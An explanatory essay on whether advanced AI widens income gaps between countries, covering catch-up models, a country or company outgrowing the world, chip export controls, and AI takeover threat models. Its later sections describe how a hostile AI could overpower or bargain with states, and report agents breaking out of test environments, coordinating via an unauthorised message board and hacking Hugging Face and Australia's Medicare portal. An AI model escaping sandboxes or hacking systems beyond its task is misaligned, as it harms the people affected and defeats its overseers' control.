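Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. The table shows e^(B×D) for several less dramatic forecasts.

| Case | Rise in annual growth | Gap with a 10-year delay | Gap with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF's high case for the United States | 0.5 points | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| AI experts' forecast for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly | 3 points | 1.35 | 1.8 |
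| Half of today's human tasks automated | 5.7 points | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Three-quarters automated | 10.1 points | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| All automated, with 18% growth | 16 points | 4.95 | 24.5 |

A simulation by the American research institute RAND falls near the lower end, with AI agents making the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With a ten-year delay, early adopters would have about 1.5 times the income of late adopters. Late adopters would therefore have about a third less income, a serious loss but much smaller than four-fifths.

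The 18% growth rate is an illustration from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), and full automation does not guarantee it. In the paper's fully automated economy, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out annually, and households invest 56% of output because returns are high. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. If households invested 25%, roughly the world's share today, growth would be 2.5%.

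Korinek and Suh also examine an economy that needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals. Each additional machine then adds less output than the one before, so growth from building more machines slows. Automated research could have the opposite effect, raising growth above 18% and causing it to keep accelerating. The central case is therefore one of many possibilities, and the evidence does not show that it is the most likely.

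The central case also requires robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point becomes "much less important" without them. If AI automated only office work, poorer countries could specialise in making physical goods, using the young workforce that ageing rich countries lack. People may also keep paying for human care, teaching and live performance even when machines could do the work, which would lower the share of tasks that machines take over.

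### If poorer countries never finish the transition

Coefficient Giving's essay assumes, for simplicity, that every country eventually completes the same curve. This is "probably too optimistic," as Coefficient Giving acknowledges. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many poor countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity more than a century after its invention.

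A country that stops automating partway fares worse than one that automates fully but late. Suppose machines eventually do all the work in the leading economies but only three-quarters of today's human tasks in a poorer one. Under the model's equations, the leaders would grow 18% a year and the poorer country about 12%. The ratio of their incomes would then double roughly every 12 years for as long as the difference in growth lasts.

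Imam and Temple provide evidence that countries can stay far behind for decades. They divided countries into four groups by how they compared with the United States in 1975, then used 1,097 five-year periods to estimate how long a country in the bottom group takes to leave it. The average was 16 years for capital per worker, 32 for education and skills, and 44 for productivity. Poor countries have found it easier to acquire machines and schooling than to build productive firms with them.

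The wait also varied with education. Countries with below-median levels took 79 years to leave the bottom productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. Imam and Temple caution that schooling may not cause the difference, because better-educated countries also tend to have better management, finance and government. Their measure is relative, so a country can grow for decades without leaving the bottom group. Even so, waits this long fit poorly with a model in which every country catches up with the leaders' automation within ten years.

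### The low-wage export route

Most countries that caught up started by exporting cheap manufactured goods. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), this has been the most reliable route to rich-country incomes, from the Industrial Revolution through the rise of economies such as South Korea and Taiwan. Low wages attracted orders, workers moved from farms to better-paid factory jobs, and firms learned by doing and moved on to more valuable products. Factory productivity has tended to catch up even in countries with weak institutions, so this route is open to more countries than most others are.

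Andersen worries that AI will close the route that late-adopting countries took in the past, which was to buy machines with their export earnings. If robots take over low-wage factory work, today's poor countries may never earn that money, and AI would then prolong their delay in adopting it.

The robot example suggests that this would not happen immediately. A robot that costs $50,000 a year cannot compete on price with a $2,000 worker, even if the worker is only a third as fast. But suppose robots cost twice as much to own and run in Lilongwe as in Seattle, and costs halve every three years. Seattle's robots would then become cheaper than Lilongwe's workers three years before Lilongwe's own robots do. During those three years, Malawian exporters would lose orders to machines they cannot yet afford to use. Those exporting to America would lose orders even earlier, because they must pay for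 shipping and some customers want faster delivery.

Developing countries were already finding it harder to industrialise before AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes two decades of *premature deindustrialisation*, in which countries run out of opportunities to industrialise sooner and at lower incomes than their predecessors did. Many governments, including some in sub-Saharan Africa, have turned to exporting digital services instead. The Center for Global Development points to the success of call centres and IT firms in the Philippines and India, and warns that AI could erode their advantage too. AI may threaten these services before it threatens factories, because answering a customer's email doesn't require a robot.

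The model leaves out trade, so the fivefold gap includes neither the loss of these exports nor possible gains from trade. A building boom in the leading economies would need copper, cobalt and energy, and richer people would travel more. Coefficient Giving expects demand for minerals and tourism to grow but thinks only some countries will benefit. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries, partly because mineral wealth can keep a bad government in power without creating many jobs.

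### If AI speeds up its own spread

AI could also shorten the delay by supplying scarce expertise, for example to a chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find enough chemical engineers. Faster progress in AI could shorten it too. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, a tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of five years instead of ten, and the final gap would shrink from 4.95 to about 2.2. Rapid progress therefore helps poorer countries in this model, provided that the falling costs reach them too. Loose regulation could also help them if rich countries restricted automation heavily, though Coefficient Giving doubts that competing powers would do so.

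The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer did, but poorer countries still use it much less. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that countries could also end up on different economic paths if some use AI more for work and study and others more for leisure.

Cheap tools have spread quickly when they solved one specific problem. Imam and Temple point out that fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala adopted mobile phones rapidly because they could call several markets before deciding where to land their catch. AI could spread just as quickly where the main obstacle is a lack of information or expertise. It would do less to fix an unreliable power supply. High profits from automation also will not bring robots to Malawi sooner if manufacturers can sell every robot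 they make to richer buyers.

### Whether the gap would close later

The model stops after 25 years, when the gap stops widening, and contains nothing that would make it narrow again. Coefficient Giving describes four ways in which events could continue:

- If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the gap stays at about 5 to 1.
- If the boost fades, the gap closes, because poorer countries are still growing fast when the leaders slow down. With a ten-year delay, it disappears ten years after the leaders' boost ends.
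- If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening.
- If poorer countries outgrow the leaders, the gap closes while everyone continues to get richer.

Economists have long expected poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones, because they have less capital and can copy what others have invented. Whether that would hold after an AI takeoff depends on what is driving growth. A country can copy a new drug formula or an open-weight model almost for free, but it has to buy robots, power stations and factories. Catching up could also be slow. A country growing two percentage points a year faster than the leaders would need about 80 years to close a fivefold income gap.

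A separate RAND report describes a similar disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Some people expect rivals to erode an early lead by investing and imitating, as they have with past technologies, while others think AGI could make a lead permanent. Even a temporary gap would affect people for decades, and the leaders could use that time to buy mines, set the terms of trade or build armed forces no one else could match.

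## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might end up producing nearly all of the world's output without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Most discussions of a decisive strategic advantage concern military power, whereas Davidson asks whether growth alone could provide one. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

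Even then, a much larger economy might not let a country dominate the others. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate terms to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

### Why growth might keep accelerating

The argument starts from the end point of Latham-Proença's model, where machines do all the work and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. More output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and some of these machines would do research that improved the next generation. Each doubling of the economy could take less time than the one before. Growth whose rate keeps rising in this way is called *superexponential*.

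Economic growth has accelerated before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop that ran for most of the past 10,000 years, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI could restart the loop by producing the new ideas that additional people used to produce.

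Most economists do not expect growth to speed up sharply. In a survey published in 2018, experts' average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the figure would stay below 5%. One reason for doubt is that growth has been steady since 1900. Another is that discoveries seem to be getting harder to make, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income growth has only held steady. A few tasks that resist automation could also hold back everything else. For example, AI might design a drug in a day, but patients would still have to take it for months in a trial.

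The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its organisers showed the experts growth rates only from 1900 onwards and did not mention AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. But the long historical record has problems too, because nobody measured world output in 10,000 BC, and a simple curve that fits the estimates well reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

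### How a lead widens

Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting size of an economy, t is time and k sets the pace. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current size, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table compares an economy of size 8 with one of size 1, about the ratio between the United States and Britain today. It uses k = 0.00125 and measures time in years.

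| Year | Larger economy | Its annual growth rate | Smaller economy | Its annual growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1% | 1 | 0.13% | 8 |
| 50 | 16 | 2% | 1.07 | 0.13% | 15 |
| 90 | 80 | 10% | 1.13 | 0.14% | 71 |
| 99 | 800 | 100% | 1.14 | 0.14% | 701 |

Most of the widening happens at the end. The ratio takes 50 years to go from 8 to 15, but later rises from 71 to about 700 in nine years. In the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in year 100. This is impossible, so the equation can describe only the period before energy, land or some other limit slows growth.

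A less extreme version requires only that one economy stay a fixed number of years ahead. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. Suppose growth then accelerates along the same path in both, still 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years. The leader is then seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large, and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

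Large economies do not grow faster than small ones just because they are large. A small country like Denmark can buy machines from Germany and use ideas from America. The equation leaves out such exchanges between countries.

### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore tightens the condition to require that a country or bloc produce more than half of world output, so that it could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them.

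Davidson cites Britain as evidence that one country could reach that share. Britain's part of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to that of the rest of the world is now about 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States roughly 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, began long before the first factories, and came partly from fast population growth. Britain also never came close to producing half of the world's output. The precedent shows that a leader's share can grow a great deal, but it gives little reason to expect an eightfold rise in particular.

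An alliance might already produce more than the rest of the world combined. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. Adding South Korea would raise that share slightly, but the original group would fall to 49% if it lost Australia alone.

A bare majority also pulls away slowly. The next table applies Davidson's equation to a leading bloc and a single rival bloc.

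| Leader's share at the start | After its output grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold | After it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A bloc that starts with 51% of world output has to grow a thousandfold before it produces 98%. Its rivals would have plenty of warning and could use the time to recruit a wavering member of the bloc.

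### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States cut off trade with Europe, it would have to recreate decades of ASML's work. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so after the break, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also cut off trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead.

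This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third while everyone else's falls to a half, the two sides end up with equal output. Suppliers can also bargain. In a later exchange, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the country in second place.

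### How technology reaches the followers

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Japan and then China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century largely by copying technology.

A small clue can be enough for rivals to copy a technology. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computation per answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a few months later, having copied and improved on American training techniques. Selling access to a model also lets rivals collect its answers and train their own models on them, a method called *distillation*. Governments can try to stop spies and hackers, but they can hardly stop foreign buyers from taking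 robots apart to learn how they work.

Much of the physical production would also be abroad. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers at a German car plant to build robots with the machines they already have. The first robots would be in Germany and would build more there. If several American AI companies competed for the plant's business, its owners might keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more, but the German government could still tax the plant.

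A country can have the factories without controlling them. American companies could buy them, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the designs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compares the situation to the mines and railways that Europeans built in Africa and India, which did not make those places powerful.

To prevent all this, a government would have to ban sales abroad that make its own companies richer but leave the country as a whole with a stronger rival. A ban might send customers to a competitor in China. And many Americans would object to excluding fellow democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included, for the sake of dominance. The Forethought essay describes two situations in which a government might try anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the state, or an American-led alliance could set out to outgrow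 authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks the alliance is more likely. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead in AI.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the clearest case of AI technology spreading, since anyone can download one. On an index that combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models, the best of which are now Chinese, have trailed the frontier by about as little. The table gives results collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

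| Published | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because companies hosted the open models incorrectly. Developers' own comparisons need even more caution. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi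 K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. None of these comparisons would reveal a company's lead if it had not released its best model.

Even a one-year lag would be short by historical standards, and open-weight models are good enough that companies in the leading country use them. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies adopting Chinese models. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models could therefore get AI software months after the leaders rather than years.

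They have no guarantee that the next model will be free. Alibaba, one of China's main developers of open-weight models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026 only through an interface that it controls, according to Epoch AI data. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but it loses its value quickly when the best models are improving fast.

### Chip export controls

Chips are easier to withhold than software because only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Davidson regards these controls as an early version of what an alliance might do. The controls have not been consistent. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers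 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in its third quarter of 2026. By November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provided Chinese customers with compute from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether the company also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

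A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this kind of rental. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of a large data centre. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. A Brazilian company therefore faces a licence requirement that an American-owned company building in Brazil may avoid, even though the rule mainly targets China.

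This is still far from an attempt to outgrow the world. The same rule formally scraps a 2025 framework that would have licensed chip sales worldwide and restricted exports of some models' parameters. The government did, however, briefly use export controls against two AI models in June 2026. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, describes the United States as committed to the global adoption of American technology, which a country trying to outgrow the others would try to prevent. American allies do not all follow the same policy, and bills in the Senate would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

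Chinese models have stayed no more than 14 months behind American ones despite the controls. This is weak evidence of what a strict embargo could do, since the controls had large gaps and nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them.

### Whether secrecy gets easier when AI does the research

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how much followers could copy, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers might still need months or years to work out how a new machine was made, and it would be obsolete by then. The leader would also find it easier to keep secrets, because when AI systems do the research inside a data centre, few people know anything worth leaking and a human spy cannot join the team.

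Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well as inventing, since the followers would have AI too and copiers start with more clues than inventors. Followers may also learn less from spies and hackers than from companies that openly publish and sell their work.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo imagines a leader six months ahead during extremely rapid progress, when the followers' AI might still be worse than the best human researchers. Davidson concedes that German companies using second-best AI could then be too slow. But he argues that AI software cannot improve at that pace forever, and that the followers' AI would catch up once progress slowed. If robots and factories took years more to multiply, the followers would still have time to copy them. Kokotajlo expects robots to multiply so quickly that the leader would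 have most of the world's useful industry before the followers' AI caught up.

The lags Epoch AI measured are about as long as the lead in this dispute. When economies grow at 3% a year, one that is six months behind produces about 1.5% less than the leader. If output doubled every month, the leader would produce 64 times as much. The short lag of open-weight models is therefore good evidence that followers can copy AI at today's pace, but it does not show whether they could copy it fast enough after a takeoff.

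*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could gain a dominant lead even if AI progress was fairly gradual. Kokotajlo has since found a mistake in that argument, which confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Like the cyclists in Coefficient Giving's comparison, two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart, while the distance between them grows as they speed up. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance still grows a little but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. To keep its lead in time, a leader therefore has to produce a large share of the world's progress itself, as well as guard its discoveries.

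### The precedent for later exclusions

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world by excluding it would set a precedent for excluding some of its own members. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them traded only with each other and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first exclusion.

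Davidson gives several reasons why they might go ahead. Some people accept such risks, as those who stage coups do, and AI might let members bind themselves never to split. The two reasons Davidson finds most convincing are a shared ideology and a government's power over its own territory. Democracies might form an alliance that excludes dictatorships without a similar reason to exclude one another, and a national government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

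The argument about government depends on the state staying stronger than its richest companies. If AI concentrated most of a country's wealth in a few companies that no longer needed many workers or voters, the government might be unable to hold the group together. France or Japan might also doubt that a shared belief in democracy would always protect them from a much stronger ally.

### Resources in space

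Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that captured the rest could in principle raise output about a billionfold, if it did not run out of materials first. Davidson treats capturing this energy as a separate route to dominance, because it does not require growth to keep accelerating on Earth.

Expanding into space would increase the leading country's share of world output only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the energy and be no further ahead. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country with a large enough lead might ignore it. Rivals would have good reason to resist long before the leader finished building in space.

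Even dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once it runs out of things to invent, other countries can catch up by copying its technology. But if it has already claimed 90% of the energy, they will have only the remaining 10% to share.

### Whether a single company could do it

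A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. To outgrow the rest of the world, it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

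The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Suppose the company buys $1 trillion of it, somewhat more than the five largest American technology investors together plan to spend in 2026, and has nine months to multiply it. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AI reaches human level, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion.

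Davidson later revised the calculation in the company's favour. The nine months should start when AI software has improved about as far as it can, because rivals' AI would still be worse until then. By that time, better AI might also have designed robots that multiply much faster. Davidson still thinks a company would probably fail. It would need the cooperation of suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large part of the profits, and its own government would have strong security reasons to step in while the company was still small enough to stop.

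## Whether an AI catastrophe would strike every region alike

The forecasts of divergence so far assume that people stay in control of AI. If an AI system with its own aims could overpower everyone, one country's lead over another would be worth little. The argument for this shared fate has three premises:

1. A hostile AI that can defeat the strongest region can defeat any region.
2. No region can cut itself off.
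3. The AI has no reason to spare one.

If all three hold, winning a race to build such a system protects nobody, including the winner. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney applies this to a *superintelligence*, an AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. If the United States built one and failed to control it, the system could disempower both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says policymakers are less familiar with this danger than with the danger that one state uses AI to dominate the others.

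The argument applies only to an AI that acts for itself, because a military AI under a government's orders has an obvious reason to spare that government's territory.

### Whether an AI that beat the strongest country could beat them all

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could defeat all of humanity combined even if no system were cleverer than a skilled person, because there could be so many copies. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training the first human-level model takes 10^30 calculations and each copy then needs 10^14 a second, that much computation could run about 300 million copies, equal in number to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, for a year. Those copies could earn money, rent more computers, recruit human allies and design weapons, so switching off one data centre might not stop them.

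This assumes that the copies work together and that defensive AI does not stop them. A less powerful system might defeat a strong country but fail against a weak one. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in about three weeks, but it could not defeat the Taliban in twenty years. An AI that crippled the United States by breaking into its power grid and weapons would have far fewer systems to break into in rural Chad. An AI that can defeat strong countries is most likely to be able to defeat weak ones too if it already has its own factories and armed robots.

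An AI that attacked too early might devastate one area and then lose. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that failed attempts could kill many people, and that weaker systems would have more need to kill to win. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Small escapes have happened since. In July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

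A larger failed attempt would probably do most of its damage where data centres and networked machines are concentrated, mainly in rich countries. It might also alarm governments into acting in time to protect everyone else. But if the AI released a pathogen, the damage would spread to other regions.

### Whether a country could cut itself off

A country with few computers has few targets for hackers, but it still depends on the rest of the world. Mali imports fuel and medicines, and a collapse abroad would interrupt both. Villages that grow their own food would cope for longer than the capital.

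How well distance would protect a region depends on the weapon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND looked for ways AI could kill every human being. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. People in remote countries with no targets would presumably have the best chance. But a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make every region uninhabitable.

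An engineered pandemic could reach every region but might spare communities that isolated themselves. Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. Isolated communities would be the main obstacle to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

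Unequal health systems matter most in disasters well short of extinction. Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients who get good hospital care and 30% of those who do not. A country without good hospitals would then lose three times as many of its patients as a country with them. If the rates were 99.9% and 99.99%, good care would leave ten times as many survivors, but both countries would lose almost all their patients.

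Covid-19 shows how unequal the response to even a milder disease can be. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with roughly three-quarters in high-income countries. But wealth did not guarantee safety. New Zealand kept deaths very low by closing its borders early, while the United States, though far better armed, had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. Closing borders would achieve much less against a pathogen that had already spread for weeks without symptoms.

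### Whether a hostile AI might spare anyone

An AI with complete power and no interest in people would probably kill them as a side effect of expanding its industry. Its factories and power plants might heat the oceans or use up the land that people live on. But Redwood Research estimates that sparing people would delay this expansion by less than a year, and probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet. Slight concern might not be enough if several AI systems were racing one another to expand.

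Redwood Research roughly guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise kill about 35% of people on average, which brings expected deaths to around half of humanity. Redwood describes its notes as speculative and low-effort, and other people get very different numbers from similar reasoning. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. If Levin is right, countries with large armies or nuclear weapons might be attacked first.

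These estimates aren't broken down by region. A death toll of 35% could mean about a third of the people in every country or everyone on some continents. Either way, survivors in every region would have lost control of their future.

A hostile AI might spare a country it needed. If it had no robots of its own, it would need a safe place for its computers, and it could offer a government money or weapons in return for protection. A poor and isolated government might find the offer especially tempting. If it accepted, its people would be safer from the AI for a while, though other countries might attack them to destroy the computers. Once the AI could defend itself, only its promise would protect the host country from it.

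### How people could lose influence without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work, taxes and military service. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages, the power to strike and much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

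The nearest existing example is a *rentier state*, which gets its money from oil or a similar source and needs little tax from its citizens. Such a government can pay to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying everyone a state income out of AI profits, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make the problem worse because people would depend on a state that no longer needs them.

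The process would probably run at different speeds in different regions. Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its oil wealth, helped by elections and courts that were well established before it found the oil. Countries with weaker institutions might lose more, and sooner. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that check without any change to the constitution. The order in which jobs disappear may therefore be a poor guide to where the harm would come first. Farmers in Ethiopia could keep their work for decades after office workers in Belgium lose theirs, but the Ethiopian government could import an automated police system much sooner.

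Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push all of them to rely on AI. A country that relied on people for defence, economic planning or regulation would fall behind one that handed these to AI, so they describe the eventual loss of human influence as "global and permanent". The pressure is strongest on states that have dangerous rivals, as South Korea does. Other states have more choice. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, so a state does not always have to copy its neighbours to survive.

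But keeping people in charge at home would not preserve a country's influence abroad. If automated economies grew much larger than Costa Rica's, they could outbid its people for energy and raw materials. Costa Ricans could then have little control over what they could afford, even if they still fully controlled their government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause enough unrest to interrupt that progress. Unrest in California or Beijing could slow AI development everywhere, but unrest in a country that buys AI without developing it would probably slow adoption only there.

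### Who decides on the risk and who bears it

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. A global catastrophe would affect them too, but they cannot vote for the governments that oversee the leading developers. Lowy Institute commentary argues that even the two leaders have an incentive to be reckless, because the whole world shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Each country may therefore race even though it knows the technology is unsafe.

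*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example of how America might decide whether to race China to superintelligence. In its example, the American government thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. On these figures, America should race. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of China going ahead is below 10%, so the decision depends on how much it trusts China to hold back too.

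A third country could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimates. Suppose Brazil cares only about whether people lose control of AI, and a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping. If America holds back, the risk to Brazil is 10% of 20%, or 2%.

| American choice | Chance of disaster as America counts it | Chance that people lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | 10% | 10% |
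| Hold back | 20% | 2% |

Brazil would therefore want the United States to hold back, even though American interests favour racing. A Brazilian government that feared domination by China or the United States would have to weigh that risk too.

Australia has already faced, on a small scale, a risk that others decided to take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that it was working on a health research task at the time. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which angered Australian officials (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The breach was nowhere near a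 catastrophe, but Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, and a poorer government might have waited longer for an answer or never found out.

### What governments without frontier developers have proposed

In September 2025 France told the UN Security Council that AI must serve peace and the common good, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. A year later the demands were more specific, and France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly main debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

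The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that more than 20 leaders signed a joint statement that month. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore. Their central demand was that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, also wants a pact between the United States and China like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and more say for middle-sized countries.

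In November, Canada joined other governments and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic in a declaration called the Paris call. Days later its prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed monitoring AI with common methods and sharing lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of his meeting with China's president included no mechanism or timetable.

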